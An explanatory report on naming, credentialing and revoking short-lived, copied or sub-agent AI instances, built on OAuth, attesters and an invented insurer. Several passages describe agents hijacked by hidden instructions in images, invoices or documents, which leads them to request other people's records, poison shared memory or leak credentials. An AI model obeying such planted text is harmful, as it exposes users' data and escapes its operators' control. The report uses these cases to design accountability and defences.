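# How to identify AI agents that are short-lived, copied, paused or run by other agents

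## What is an agent instance, and why is it hard to name one?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a task by calling tools and services. For example, an agent that books a trip may read a calendar, query an airline's system and send a payment, choosing each step based on the last result. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (an industry body for login standards), distinguishes agents, which act on decisions their model makes while running, from simple chatbots, which only produce text.

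Each system that an agent calls needs to know who is asking so it can decide whether to accept the request. Engineers designed most of today's identification methods for people, who log in, and for server programs, which an administrator sets up once and leaves running for years. Agents fit neither pattern well. A company may start an agent for a four-minute job, let it start several helpers, pause it overnight, copy it halfway through, or return it to an earlier state.

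### The units: class, deployment, session, instance

The word "agent" covers several things that need different names. Norwick, an invented insurer, has designed three agents: one assesses claims, one answers customers' questions and one checks documents for fraud. Each design is an agent class, made up of code, instructions, permitted tools and usually a default model. Norwick sells motor, home, travel and pet insurance, and it has installed each class separately for each type of insurance. A deployment is one such installation, which one organisation runs for one purpose, so Norwick has 12 deployments.

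Together the deployments handle 4,000 sessions a day. A session is one continuous piece of work or conversation, such as a claim for a dented car door. In each session, a main agent starts five helpers, each with its own task, such as reading the photographs or looking up the policy. Each of these six agents is an instance, which is one running agent with its own context (the text and data its model is working from) and its own history, distinct from other runs of the same class. Each helper is also a sub-agent, which is an instance started by another instance, called its parent. With six instances per session, the deployments create 24,000 instances a day, or one every 3.6 seconds on average.

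Outside this example, people use these terms loosely. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) uses "agent" for the configured deployment and "workload" for the running process, and notes that one configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. Karl McGuinness, an identity engineer who has drafted several proposals in this area, defines an instance in two ways. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (2026) lets an instance be "a specific agent session, task execution, or runtime", but *Client Instances Are Actors, Not New Clients* excludes user sessions and uses the term only for the running program. At Norwick, the first definition could give one instance per claim, and the second would give six.

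### Identifiers, credentials and attributes

An identifier is a string that refers to an agent. Norwick might give the main agent on the car-door claim the identifier "motor-claims-58213". The identifier alone doesn't prove who is using it, because anyone who reads it can repeat it. A credential is data, such as a key or token, that lets its holder prove an identity or use a permission. An attribute is a fact about the agent, such as its model, its owner or the department it works for. Many agents can share an attribute, and it can change while an agent keeps running.

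A product can store an agent's name and its credentials in different places. Microsoft's *Agent identities* explains that an agent identity in the Entra directory has a permanent object ID but no credentials of its own. A template called a blueprint holds the keys and obtains tokens for every agent identity created from it. Because these identities all rely on the same blueprint's keys, Microsoft's *How to plan agent identity architecture* warns that an attacker who compromises a blueprint can affect every identity under it.

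Nobody has settled which attributes belong in an agent's identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether to tie an identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of the responses and is still taking comments.

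### How an instance gets an access token

Most of the proposals for agents build on OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether one application may use data held in another. IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021) gives the example of a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer logs in to an authorization server, which checks who is asking and gives the printing service an access token, so the customer doesn't have to give the service a password. The token is a credential that expires, and the photo site checks it before releasing the photos.

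In its plain form this is a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use, including a thief. A proof-of-possession key is a secret key that the sender must use along with the token, so a stolen token is useless on its own. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines the common version, in which the sender signs a new proof for every request. The proof covers the type of request, the address it goes to, the time and, when a token accompanies it, a hash (a digital fingerprint) of that token.

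The key shows that the sender of a request is the party that obtained the token, but not who that party is. Any program can generate a key, and Fett and colleagues state that their mechanism does not authenticate the client. Another party, the attester, has to connect the key with a known instance. The attester vouches for the instance and assigns its identifier, and is often the platform that runs the agents.

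Suppose the policyholder has agreed to let Norwick read the car's service history, which an outside vehicle-records service keeps. With all the parts in place, the main agent would get the history as follows.

1. Norwick's platform starts the instance and equips it with a pair of linked keys, one private and one public.
2. The attester signs a short statement that contains the instance's identifier and its public key.
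3. The instance sends the authorization server that statement, evidence of the policyholder's consent, and a proof signed with the private key.
4. The authorization server checks all three and issues an access token with an expiry time, the instance's identifier and a fingerprint of the public key.
5. The instance sends the token and a fresh proof to the vehicle-records service, which checks that the two match and returns the service history.

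In McGuinness's worked example, the attester's statement is valid for five minutes and the token for thirty minutes. Some parts of the process are more mature than others. OAuth is used across the web, and the proof-of-possession method has been a published standard since September 2023. Attesters already vouch for ordinary server processes through SPIFFE, a framework that Otsuka and colleagues rate as ready for production. Putting an attested agent instance's name into an OAuth token, as in steps 2 and 4, is still a proposal, which McGuinness submitted as an individual draft in July 2026.

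Even with a finished standard, the authorization server would have to trust the attester to assign identifiers properly, because it can verify the attester's signature but not how the attester assigns them. McGuinness warns that an attester that gives one identifier to a whole pool of instances silently removes the separation between them that the scheme is meant to provide.

### The life of one instance

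The main agent on the car-door claim begins with its class's instructions and an empty history. Somebody has to name it at that moment, and the first question is whether a service outside Norwick has any reason to rely on the name. As the agent reads the policy and the service history, each result enters its context and affects what it does next, so within minutes it differs from every other instance of the motor claims deployment. If one of its requests causes harm, another question is whether the service that received it can tell which instance sent it.

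Next it starts its five sub-agents. The one that reads photographs doesn't need the service history, but it may need some access of its own. Does it request that access under its own name or its parent's, and how much of the parent's permission does it receive?

One photograph is missing, and the policyholder will send it tomorrow, so Norwick saves the agent's state to disk and shuts the process down. South points out that a long task can outlast its initial tokens, and by morning the agent's credentials have expired. Is the resumed agent the same instance, and who decides whether it should get its permissions back? It may also resume on a different machine with a new key, and a service that identified it by its old key would not recognise it. McGuinness handles this by forbidding attesters to derive the identifier from the key, so the identifier stays the same when the agent moves.

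An engineer can also fork the agent, starting two new instances from one saved state, for example so that a claims manager can compare two settlement offers. Both instances remember the same morning's work. Unless the platform intervenes, they also have the same identifier and private key, so a signed proof can't show which instance produced it. It is unclear which of them, if either, is "motor-claims-58213".

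Later the agent misreads an invoice, and the engineer rolls it back to a checkpoint (a saved state) from an hour before. The agent had ordered a payment during that hour and now has no record of it, although the bank does. One could call the restored agent the same instance with a gap in its memory, or a new instance with an old one's memories. The choice affects who is responsible for the payment and whether the agent may order it again.

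When the claim closes, the platform deletes the instance. Tokens it obtained may stay valid for some minutes, and the bank's logs will contain its identifier for years. Under McGuinness's rule, Norwick can't give that identifier to another agent while it still matters to an audit, because reuse would attach one instance's record to another.

### One client registration for 24,000 instances

These questions matter little when a service cannot distinguish individual instances, which is usually the case. In OAuth, the application that asks for access is the client. Authorization servers were built for a modest number of clients, each registered once by an administrator. Norwick registers its platform with the vehicle-records service, receives a single client identifier, and runs everything under it. As McGuinness puts it, "every agent session collapses into one identity", so the 24,000 instances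 that run each day appear to the service as one client.

Suppose one photo-reading sub-agent gets stuck in a loop and sends the service thousands of requests a minute. The service can slow down Norwick or cut it off, but either would affect all 12 deployments. Afterwards, its log shows that Norwick's client acted for a certain policyholder, which narrows the search to the six instances in that policyholder's session. When an agent works without a user, as the fraud checker might overnight, the log doesn't even show a policyholder. Proof-of-possession keys help a little. If each instance has its own key, the service can tell their requests apart and could throttle one instance, but it couldn't identify which agent that was or which parent had started it.

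McGuinness, who proposes a remedy, illustrates the problem with an invented incident. At 14:32 an instance of a vendor's planning agent, acting for a user called Alice, copies 80,000 customer records to an outside address. The token was valid, Alice had approved the access and the key matched. The customer's security team can establish all of this from the log, but not which of the vendor's thousands of running agents made the call, whether another agent had started it, or whether anything short of disabling the whole client would stop it. A vendor with good internal records could answer some of those questions, but the customer would have to ask, because it cannot recover an instance identifier that the token never contained.

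Many organisations do not yet have even one registered client per platform. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent holders of an identity, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that a service accepts from anyone who has them. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that people commonly give agents their own passwords. A service may then be unable to tell the agent from the human. Fisher and Galluzzo add that companies commonly deploy short-lived agents without realising that the credentials should be short-lived too.

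The problem of telling copies of one client apart is older than AI agents. Richer (2010) proposed extra fields in OAuth requests to do this, mainly for the user's convenience. Slack, the workplace chat service, lets one registered app run in thousands of workspaces. McGuinness observes that Slack distinguishes these installations with its own identifiers, which other companies' systems can't interpret.

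Registering every instance as a separate client would create more registrations than administrators could review. McGuinness estimates that 1,000 agents with five short-lived sub-agents a day would generate about 1.8 million registrations a year. Norwick would need nearly 8.8 million, or one every 3.6 seconds. Each registration is supposed to record a decision to trust an application, and no administrator can make decisions that quickly. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, relied on a method that lets any client register itself without an administrator. South criticises this method for producing a large number of anonymous clients.

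### Where the comparison with people and servers fails

Identity systems for people rely on each person having one body and one continuous history. A fingerprint taken at enrolment still identifies the same person years later, and a person's history continues through sleep and changes of job. Otsuka and colleagues describe four ways in which agents differ. Every part of an agent's make-up (weights, instructions, credentials) can be changed. Its working context resets often. Its behaviour is not stable enough to identify it, since the same input can produce different outputs. It also has no legal standing, so responsibility has to be traced to a person or an organisation. In addition, the same weights can run in many places at once, and Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying an agent to particular hardware.

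Long-running servers are easier to identify and manage than agents. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* lists three assumptions behind the company's older application identities: long-term stability, known ownership and a managed lifecycle. An agent, by contrast, may exist for only minutes, and an automated workflow may create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. Conventional server software also follows rules that its programmers wrote, so an administrator can predict which data it will use and grant access to match. This is harder with an agent, which chooses its steps as it runs.

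Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity for agents needs to be designed from first principles. NIST takes nearly the opposite view, that agent identity should build on OAuth, SPIFFE and related standards. NIST's position looks stronger for starting an instance and getting it a token, because standards already exist for most of the five steps above. The case for a new design is stronger for forks and rollbacks, because copying a saved state also copies any key inside it.

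The contrast between agents and servers can also be exaggerated. Cloud operators have run short-lived, identical copies of server programs for years, and Booth and colleagues ask how agent systems differ from them. Microsoft's guidance treats the two alike, recommending that replicas of an agent share one identity because adding copies is "a runtime concern, not an identity concern". That makes sense as long as the copies are interchangeable, as replicas of a web server normally are, since they give the same reply to the same request. Two of Norwick's photo readers run the same code, but if one has just opened an image containing hidden hostile instructions, it alone may start requesting records it doesn't need.

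## Should an identifier name the class, the deployment, the session or the instance?

Suppose a photo reader at Norwick has opened the image with hidden instructions and is now requesting other people's vehicle records. The vehicle-records service can stop it only by blocking an identifier the service has received. If that identifier names the whole class of claims assessors, the block also stops a third of Norwick's work. If it names only the photo reader, nothing else stops, but Norwick has to create 24,000 such identifiers a day. What the identifier names also determines what an investigator can learn from a log and affects how easily services can follow one user from task to task.

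### Comparing the four levels

If each of Norwick's 12 deployments handles an equal share of the 4,000 daily sessions, the levels compare as follows.

| Level | What stops when a service blocks one identifier | What a log entry establishes | Identifiers Norwick needs | What the identifier reveals about a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | About 1,333 sessions a day | Which design acted | 3 | Very little, because many users share it |
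| Deployment | About 333 sessions a day | Which installation acted, such as motor claims | 12 | Little, unless the deployment serves one user |
| Session | One session, with its six instances | Which claim or conversation the request belonged to | 4,000 a day, or about 1.5 million a year | Links all requests in one claim |
| Instance | One instance | Which running agent acted | 24,000 a day, or about 8.8 million a year | Links one agent's requests for as long as it runs |

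Blocking an instance is useful only when the fault lies in one agent. If Norwick has given faulty instructions to every claims assessor, a service that has only instance identifiers would have to block 8,000 of them a day, and each agent could act before the block reached it. Blocking an instance can also fail against a single hijacked agent. If the photo reader on the car-door claim is blocked, the main agent may get no answer from it and start another one, which gets a new identifier and opens the same image. Blocking the session would stop both photo readers.

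For an audit, a narrower identifier is usually better. A deployment identifier shows that Norwick's motor claims assessor requested a record, a session identifier narrows this to the car-door claim, and an instance identifier narrows it to the photo reader. But a narrow identifier doesn't automatically reveal the wider ones. If it is a random string, an auditor can trace it to the motor deployment only if Norwick has kept a record linking the two, and that record has to outlast the agent.

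### The argument for identifying each instance

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that identifiers should name the instance. They compare such an identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which picks out one Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance and incident history, as well as to facts about all 747s. Documentation for an AI system covers only what is true of all its instances. Those instances can behave differently, because users give them different instructions, attackers hijack some of them and some malfunction. Knowing which system an instance belongs to is therefore not enough to tell whether that instance is safe to deal with.

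They define an instance as "an abstraction that corresponds to a context window and an (initial) user". In a chatbot, this is roughly one conversation. Asking for a new answer to the same question creates a new instance, because the two answers can lead to separate conversations. The user can also be a program, so each of the six agents on Norwick's car-door claim would count as an instance. The photo reader, for example, has its own context window, and its initial user is the main agent.

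In one of their cases, an agent that uses many online services to recommend films and products malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can revoke the token it issued to the agent, but this doesn't keep the agent off other forums, and no forum knows that others are having trouble with the same agent. If the agent had to show the same ID everywhere, the company that runs it would receive several complaints about that ID and could shut down only that agent.

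In another case, an auditor checks an agent's history for hostile instructions and attaches a certificate to its ID. The certificate makes sense only for an instance, since a service can learn nothing about the next photo reader from one photo reader's clean history. The certificate also needs protection against copying, or a hijacked agent could present a clean agent's ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers sign the IDs and bind them to each instance's output.

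These cases are hypothetical, and Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people. They would let agents without IDs keep using services, perhaps at a lower rate. In the case about scam calls, they concede that the police could often trace the caller through internet addresses anyway, so IDs would mainly save time.

### Where the definition strains

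A footnote to the definition excludes memory and refers to an appendix, which defines an instance by the whole history of interaction since the system was loaded for its first user, instead of by the context window. When a long claim fills the main agent's context window, Norwick's platform may summarise the earlier work and continue in a fresh window. This starts a new instance under the first definition but not under the appendix's.

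Instance identifiers are harder to apply when agents share memory. Suppose Norwick's claims assessors keep notes about garages in a common store. One of them reads hostile text in an invoice and saves a note that this garage's bills need no checking, and over the next month 50 other assessors rely on it. Chan and colleagues treat instances as causally independent unless they interact or change something they share, such as a bank account. If reading a note counted as an interaction, most assessors would have interacted with many earlier ones, and a clean history for one instance would again establish little. Blocking the assessor that wrote the note would also leave the note in the store.

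The paper's appendix discusses copied and merged instances, and interference between two instances on one processor, but not memory stores shared between instances. Elsewhere, the paper lists external memory among the things an ID could describe, for example to warn that the memory contains a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its restrictions). For a shared store, that warning would belong with the deployment, because it applies to every instance that reads the store.

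Companies also can't always detect where an instance begins. A user can paste an old conversation into a new chat, giving the new instance the old one's history without any record linking the two instances.

### What Google and Microsoft identify

Google's identifier names the deployment. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, a developer can give an agent an identity when creating its entry in Agent Runtime, Google's hosting service, before uploading any code. The identifier contains the organisation, the project, the location and a permanent ID for the hosted agent. Norwick would have 12 of these identifiers. An administrator can grant access to one agent, every agent in a project or every agent in the organisation. Because agents are grouped by project and organisation rather than by design, Norwick could cut off all its claims assessors with one rule only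 if it had put them in a project of their own.

When logging is on, an entry shows both the agent and the user if the agent acts for someone, but only the agent if it acts on its own authority. An investigator would see the motor claims deployment and the policyholder for the car-door claim, but only the deployment for the overnight fraud checker.

Microsoft's Entra directory leaves more of the choice to the customer. As described earlier, each agent identity there comes from a blueprint, a template that holds the keys. Microsoft's list of deployment patterns includes these:

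- A single agent for a single job gets one blueprint and one identity.
- A group of agents with different roles gets one identity per role. Microsoft's example is a retailer with three agents, for store stock, product comparison and suppliers.
- An agent that serves separate departments or users can have one identity for each, up to the low hundreds.
- A "digital worker" with its own mailbox and a human manager gets an identity paired with a user account.
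- A coordinating agent can create a temporary identity for one interaction, which inherits permissions from the blueprint, and delete it when the session ends.

The role pattern falls between two of the levels in the table. If the six agents in each Norwick session have fixed roles, Norwick would need 72 identities, six for each deployment. Blocking the identity for motor photo readers would stop about 333 instances a day and leave the other roles running. The temporary identity comes closest to the session level, and its advantage is that an attacker who compromises it can use it only until the task ends.

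Disabling a blueprint instantly blocks every identity under it, which Microsoft's best-practice guide describes as a rapid kill switch. This blocks a single class only if that class has its own blueprint. Microsoft's *Plan your agent identity architecture* recommends one blueprint per trust boundary, a group of agents that a single break-in would expose together. Such a group can include several classes.

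The word "instance" is ambiguous in this documentation. The best-practice guide recommends a unique identity for each "agent instance", but the list of patterns tells customers not to create one for each running copy. The two agree if "agent instance" means something like a deployment. That reading fits the guide's reason, which is that an administrator can then disable one agent without affecting others. Google Cloud uses "Agent Runtime instance" for the hosted agent, which is also a deployment.

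### The case against a directory entry for every instance

Microsoft advises against creating a separate identity for each meeting, document or other short-lived object at high volume because, it says, directories can't practically handle it today. In Entra, Microsoft allows 250 agent identities per blueprint when an outside platform creates them with its own permissions rather than on behalf of a signed-in administrator. Microsoft's own agent platforms are exempt. If Norwick ran such an outside platform with a single blueprint, and work arrived evenly around the clock, one identity per session would exceed the limit once the average session lasted more than 90 minutes, even if each deletion freed a place immediately. One identity per instance would exceed it once the average instance lasted more than 15 minutes. A claim can last far longer than either, for example when it waits overnight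 for a photograph.

Creating the entry also takes time. Microsoft warns that the delay is unpredictable when identities are created while a system runs, and that designers should consider it where speed matters. A platform that creates an identity and immediately tries to attach a user account to it may get an error, and Microsoft recommends retrying after increasingly long waits. A few seconds could double the running time of a photo reader, but would matter little to an agent that will handle a claim for a week.

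The records would also be hard to review. Every Entra agent identity must have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for its purpose, and Microsoft recommends that sponsors confirm every six to twelve months that each agent is still needed. That check makes no sense for an agent that ran for four minutes last March. Norwick might still have to keep the records, because financial institutions must retain certain records for fixed periods, as Chan and colleagues point out. If the period were seven years, Norwick would hold about 61 million records.

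McGuinness adds an objection about trust. A service that has approved Norwick's application once can apply one policy to it. If every instance registers as its own application, the service receives thousands of unrelated names and can no longer apply one policy to the application behind them.

Microsoft goes further and says that separate identities for running copies bring no benefit for audit, access control or accountability. That claim is too strong for agents, because copies like the hijacked photo reader are not interchangeable. *Agent identity and access management*, a post from the software vendor Solo.io, makes the same objection to how SPIFFE is currently used on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running server programs. The practical objections to separate identities concern permanent directory entries, and they apply much less to an identifier that exists only in a token and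 a log.

### Joining a lasting record to a temporary identifier

A layered design uses both a lasting identifier for the deployment and a temporary one for each instance. Norwick registers the motor claims deployment once, with an owner, a purpose and a set of permissions, and an administrator reviews that record. When an instance starts, the attester gives it a temporary identifier, which no administrator reviews and no directory stores. The instance's token contains both identifiers. The vehicle-records service uses the deployment's record to decide what the agent may read, and the temporary identifier to count that instance's requests, slow it down or block it.

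In McGuinness's worked example, a project-tracking service sets rate limits on the pair of identifiers, so it can slow down one runaway session without affecting the platform's other agents. Its audit entry names the user, the instance, the model and the issue the agent updated. The client registration is the lasting half of the pair. Norwick, which has a single registration for everything, would have to create 12 before an outside service could tell motor claims from pet claims, but an administrator could still manage that many.

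Some individual systems use two-part names. Microsoft's *Agent Identity and Lifecycle*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AutoGen, describes an ID that combines an agent type with a key. For instance, a code-review agent has the type "code_reviewer" and a key taken from the review request's ID. This two-part ID serves as an address for messages, but an outside service cannot use it to verify the agent. Chan and colleagues propose a similar string, with one part for the system and one for the instance.

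Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) demonstrates a system in which a one-hour certificate identifies the long-running service that makes the connection, and a token sent over that connection identifies the agent and the user. Several agents can then share one server process and still be identified separately.

A single string can also contain both layers, but a service may misread it. In *Workload Identifier*, Rosomakho and Salowey (2026) define a format for naming running software, with examples such as "service/payment" and "service/payment/instance/1234". They warn services not to treat identifiers with the same beginning as equivalent unless a policy explicitly says so. A service that trusted everything under "service/payment" might admit a test program that the issuer had put there for convenience. Norwick would do better to send the deployment and the instance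 as separate fields, or to tell the service exactly how to read the combined string.

The layered design is less mature than its parts. AutoGen's names and Red Hat's demonstration work today, but neither gives unrelated companies a common way to recognise an instance. TrueFoundry, which sells gateway software for agents, lists credentials for each instance under a stable agent identity as "coming soon" and promises that customers will be able to set policy for the whole fleet and revoke a single instance. McGuinness's agent profile builds on *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (2026), an earlier McGuinness proposal that a successor draft has already replaced. The naming format is further along, and in July 2026 Rosomakho and Salowey asked their IETF working group to begin the format's final review.

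### What a long-lived identifier reveals

An instance identifier links every request the instance makes. This hardly matters for a photo reader that runs for twenty seconds, but it does for a personal assistant that runs for years. The assistant might book a physiotherapist, ask for a loan quote and renew a pet insurance policy, all under one identifier. Each company sees only its own requests, but any two can use the identifier to combine their records, which makes it a pseudonym for the user. If one company also has a delivery address, the combined records can be linked to the user's name.

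Chan and colleagues compare this to the way cookies track people across websites. They add that timestamps in incident reports could help outsiders identify a user, and that attackers or governments might obtain the deployer's list of which ID belongs to which account. Advertisers and political campaigns could also target a long-running assistant to influence what it recommends to its user.

How easily a user can be tracked therefore depends more on how long an identifier lasts and how many people share it than on its level. A deployment identifier that thousands of policyholders share reveals little about any of them. But if the deployment serves one person, as under Microsoft's pattern of one identity per user, its identifier is a pseudonym for that person from the start. A session identifier for an injury claim that stays open for eight months reveals more than the identifiers of six instances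 that each ran for minutes.

McGuinness recommends that platforms limit an instance's lifetime to its task or session and that the identifier not follow a user between settings that the user would consider separate. This protection also makes it harder for outsiders to recognize the same agent across tasks. The forums in Chan and colleagues' example could identify the malfunctioning agent because they had all seen the same ID. If the agent had a new ID for each task, only the company running it could connect the complaints, and the forums would depend on that company to respond.

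The added exposure also depends on what the service already knows. In McGuinness's example, the token contains the user's email address, so the service learns little more about who the user is from the instance identifier. The exposure matters more at a search engine or price-comparison site that would not otherwise know who the user is. The wording of an identifier can also reveal information. Every recipient of "motor-claims-58213" can see that somebody has made a motor claim, which a random string would not reveal. Rosomakho and Salowey permit descriptive names because such names help with audits, but advise issuers to consider what outsiders will learn from them.

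### Choosing a level

Permissions fit best at the deployment level because a deployment has one owner and one purpose, and Norwick can review 12 sets of permissions properly. The class is the right level for withdrawing a faulty design. A policyholder's complaint usually concerns a session, and blocking the session is also the surest way to stop a task whose main agent keeps replacing its helpers. Instance identifiers are most useful for slowing down one agent and for finding out which one a hostile input has taken over. An agent that pays claims needs an instance identifier, but an agent that only reads public web pages may not.

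People disagree about whether outside services should be able to identify individual instances. Microsoft recommends shared identities for high volumes, with session identifiers inside the application to keep interactions apart. This is practical now and reveals less about users to outsiders, but the vehicle-records service would have to call Norwick, possibly at night, to find out which agent was misbehaving. McGuinness's design lets the service act without that call. For services that move money or hold personal records, being able to stop one agent immediately seems worth revealing more about users, provided the identifier expires with the task.

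The standards proposals don't settle which level an identifier should name either. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Okta and other companies, requires every agent to have exactly one identifier of this kind, which stays stable for the lifetime of the identity. It defines an agent as running software that works with a model and tools until it reaches a stopping condition. The draft adopts Rosomakho and Salowey's identifier format, which lets the issuer decide whether an identifier covers one running copy or many. Norwick could follow both documents with 12 identifiers or with 24,000 a day, and an outside service couldn't tell from the identifier alone which Norwick had chosen.

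## How are credentials issued and revoked for thousands of short-lived agents?

Each of Norwick's 24,000 daily instances needs a credential that should stop working when the instance ends. Software can issue credentials at that rate, and standards writers have proposed detailed procedures for doing so. Revoking them is harder, because a service may keep accepting a credential without checking with the issuer that it is still valid.

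### Issuing a token to one instance

McGuinness's agent profile works through a complete example. Alice uses an AI assistant to sort the issues in her project tracker. The company that runs the assistant has registered it once with an authorization server. The registration names the company's control plane, the software that starts, supervises and stops its agents, as an attester for the assistant's instances. Issuance follows the steps outlined earlier for Norwick, with more checks.

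1. Alice logs in and approves the assistant's access to the tracker. Her approval covers the assistant as a whole, and the server returns a one-time code as evidence of it.
2. The control plane starts an instance, gives it its own key and assigns it an identifier ending in "sess-9f2c".
3. The control plane signs an assertion, a short statement that contains the identifier, a fingerprint of the instance's key, the name of the registered client, the server it is meant for and a serial number. The assertion expires after 300 seconds.
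4. The instance sends the server the code, the assertion, the company's own proof that it is the registered client, and a fresh proof signed with the instance's key.
5. The server checks that the company has listed this attester, that the signature is valid, that the assertion concerns this client, that the serial number is new and that the instance holds the key.
6. The server issues an access token that expires after 1,800 seconds. It names Alice as the user and sess-9f2c as the acting instance, and it allows the instance to read projects and edit issues.

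The token expires about 25 minutes after the assertion does. If the control plane shuts sess-9f2c down after one minute, none of these steps notifies the tracker, and the token remains valid.

The draft requires a company that has registered for the scheme to send an assertion with nearly every request for a new token. Otherwise, a hijacked instance could leave it out and receive an ordinary token that doesn't name the instance. The company should also check in advance that the server supports the scheme, because OAuth lets servers ignore request fields they don't recognise. An older server might issue a token with neither an instance name nor a key fingerprint, without giving an error. Hidden instructions in a document could also get a language model to reveal the agent's credentials, so Kasselman and colleagues add that the model must never have access to them, and the key should be kept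 in the software around the model.

McGuinness's profile is still an individual draft in its first version, and it expires on 5 January 2027 unless renewed. McGuinness has also replaced the draft it builds on with a newer one, so anyone implementing the profile would have to check that it is compatible with the replacement.

According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told the OAuth working group in June that people had submitted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months. He asked how many anyone had deployed and how many were AI-generated. The group's chair wanted to see people willing to implement a draft before the group spent time on it. By September 2026, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which mostly combines existing standards, and replaced it with a version under the group's own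 name.

### How far to trust the attester

In Alice's case the company vouches for its own agents. McGuinness distinguishes three levels of assurance, according to who the attester is and what evidence it has:

- A platform can vouch for itself. The assertion then reflects the platform's own bookkeeping, and its value depends on keeping the control plane separate from the agents it describes.
- The attester can include hardware evidence, for example from a processor that runs programs in a protected area and signs a description of what is running there.
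- An independent party can vouch for the instance. An insurer might do this for agents it runs on another company's platform.

The platform can give less assurance about an agent that runs on a user's laptop. It can confirm that a logged-in account opened the session and presented a certain key, but not that the laptop is free of malware.

The draft defines no standard token field for the level. McGuinness deliberately left it out, reasoning that the level is the server's own judgement about an attester and that a standard field would make it look like an attested fact. The vehicle-records service would therefore have to get Norwick's level from a contract or from a field it had agreed on with the authorization server.

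Attesters for ordinary server programs already make fairly thorough checks. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, which runs a small program on each machine. Before issuing a credential, SPIRE compares the requesting process with registered facts, such as its user account, its Kubernetes service account and the fingerprint of its software image. A rogue process on the same machine therefore can't get another program's credential just by requesting it. But two of Norwick's photo readers could match on all these facts. To tell them apart, the attester would need more information, such as the control plane's record of starting each one.

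Even at the higher levels, the authorization server can't check how the attester assigns identifiers. If forty instances shared one identifier but had different keys, the server might treat that as a warning sign, although a single instance can also change its key legitimately. If they shared a key too, their tokens would look like those of one busy agent. An attester could also reuse an old identifier, and a block on the earlier instance would then stop the new one. Hardware evidence doesn't help, because it describes the machine and its software rather than the identifiers the attester has assigned.

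McGuinness says companies should list only attesters whose practices they have audited. When a platform is its own attester, the company is in effect auditing itself, so an outside service that wants more assurance has to ask for an independent attester or inspect the platform's practices under a contract.

The draft also allows an alternative to assertions, called a client attestation. With these, the authorization server controls which attesters can vouch for a company's agents, whereas with assertions the company's registration sets that limit. A server that trusts the wrong attester could accept false agents under the company's name. Some issuers also keep client attestations valid for hours or days.

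### Tokens that outlive their tasks

The simplest way to withdraw a credential is to let it expire. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, an article for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, estimates what happens when expiry comes too late. The example has 100 agents, each of which completes 1,000 two-minute tasks a day and receives a 15-minute token for each task. Every token stays valid for 13 minutes after its task has ended, so the daily total is

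100 agents × 1,000 tasks × 13 minutes = 1,300,000 minutes, or about 21,667 agent-hours.

On average, about 903 unneeded tokens would be valid at any moment. The assumptions are slightly inconsistent, because 1,000 two-minute tasks would take an agent more than 33 hours one at a time, so each agent would have to overlap some tasks to finish them in a day. If the 100 agents worked nonstop on one task at a time, they would complete 72,000 tasks a day and leave 15,600 agent-hours of unneeded token validity.

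The table keeps Artis's 100,000 tasks a day and varies the token's lifetime. Because real tasks differ in length, it also includes a case in which half the tasks take one minute and half take three. Agents renew a token only when it expires.

| Token lifetime | Unneeded agent-hours a day, all tasks two minutes | Unneeded agent-hours a day, mixed tasks | Requests to the issuer a day, mixed tasks | Requests from one agent that runs for eight hours |
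|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, as in McGuinness's example | 46,667 | 46,667 | 100,000 | 16 |
| 15 minutes | 21,667 | 21,667 | 100,000 | 32 |
| 5 minutes | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 96 |
| 2 minutes | 0 | 1,667 | 150,000 | 240 |

Cutting the token lifetime from 15 minutes to five removes more than three quarters of the unneeded time and adds no requests, because every task still fits within one token. Two-minute tokens remove most of the rest, but the three-minute tasks then need a renewal, which increases the issuer's work by half and gives each of those tasks another chance to fail. For jobs of this length, five minutes looks like the better choice.

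Artis designed and recommends a security pattern in which a service issues each token for a single task. The article predicts that the time credentials stay valid but unneeded will fall to nearly zero, because they expire when the task is complete. But tokens last five minutes by default, which would still leave 5,000 unneeded agent-hours a day unless something cancelled each token early.

The calculation measures time rather than risk. A leftover token is dangerous only if somebody steals it, and a thief who steals a key-bound token also needs the private key. If the platform destroys the key when the instance ends, and nobody has copied it, the leftover token is useless. The large totals therefore matter most for bearer tokens. A short lifetime also does little against a photo reader that has followed hidden instructions, because the reader has a valid token and the right key for as long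 as it runs. Tight limits on what the token permits help more in that case, and McGuinness makes the same point about agent identity in general.

### Revoking one instance

Kasselman and colleagues present short credential lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. This is plainly right for an agent that runs for twenty seconds, since nobody could notice a problem and cancel its token before it finished. But if a token lasts 30 minutes, or an agent keeps renewing its token, someone needs a way to stop the agent early.

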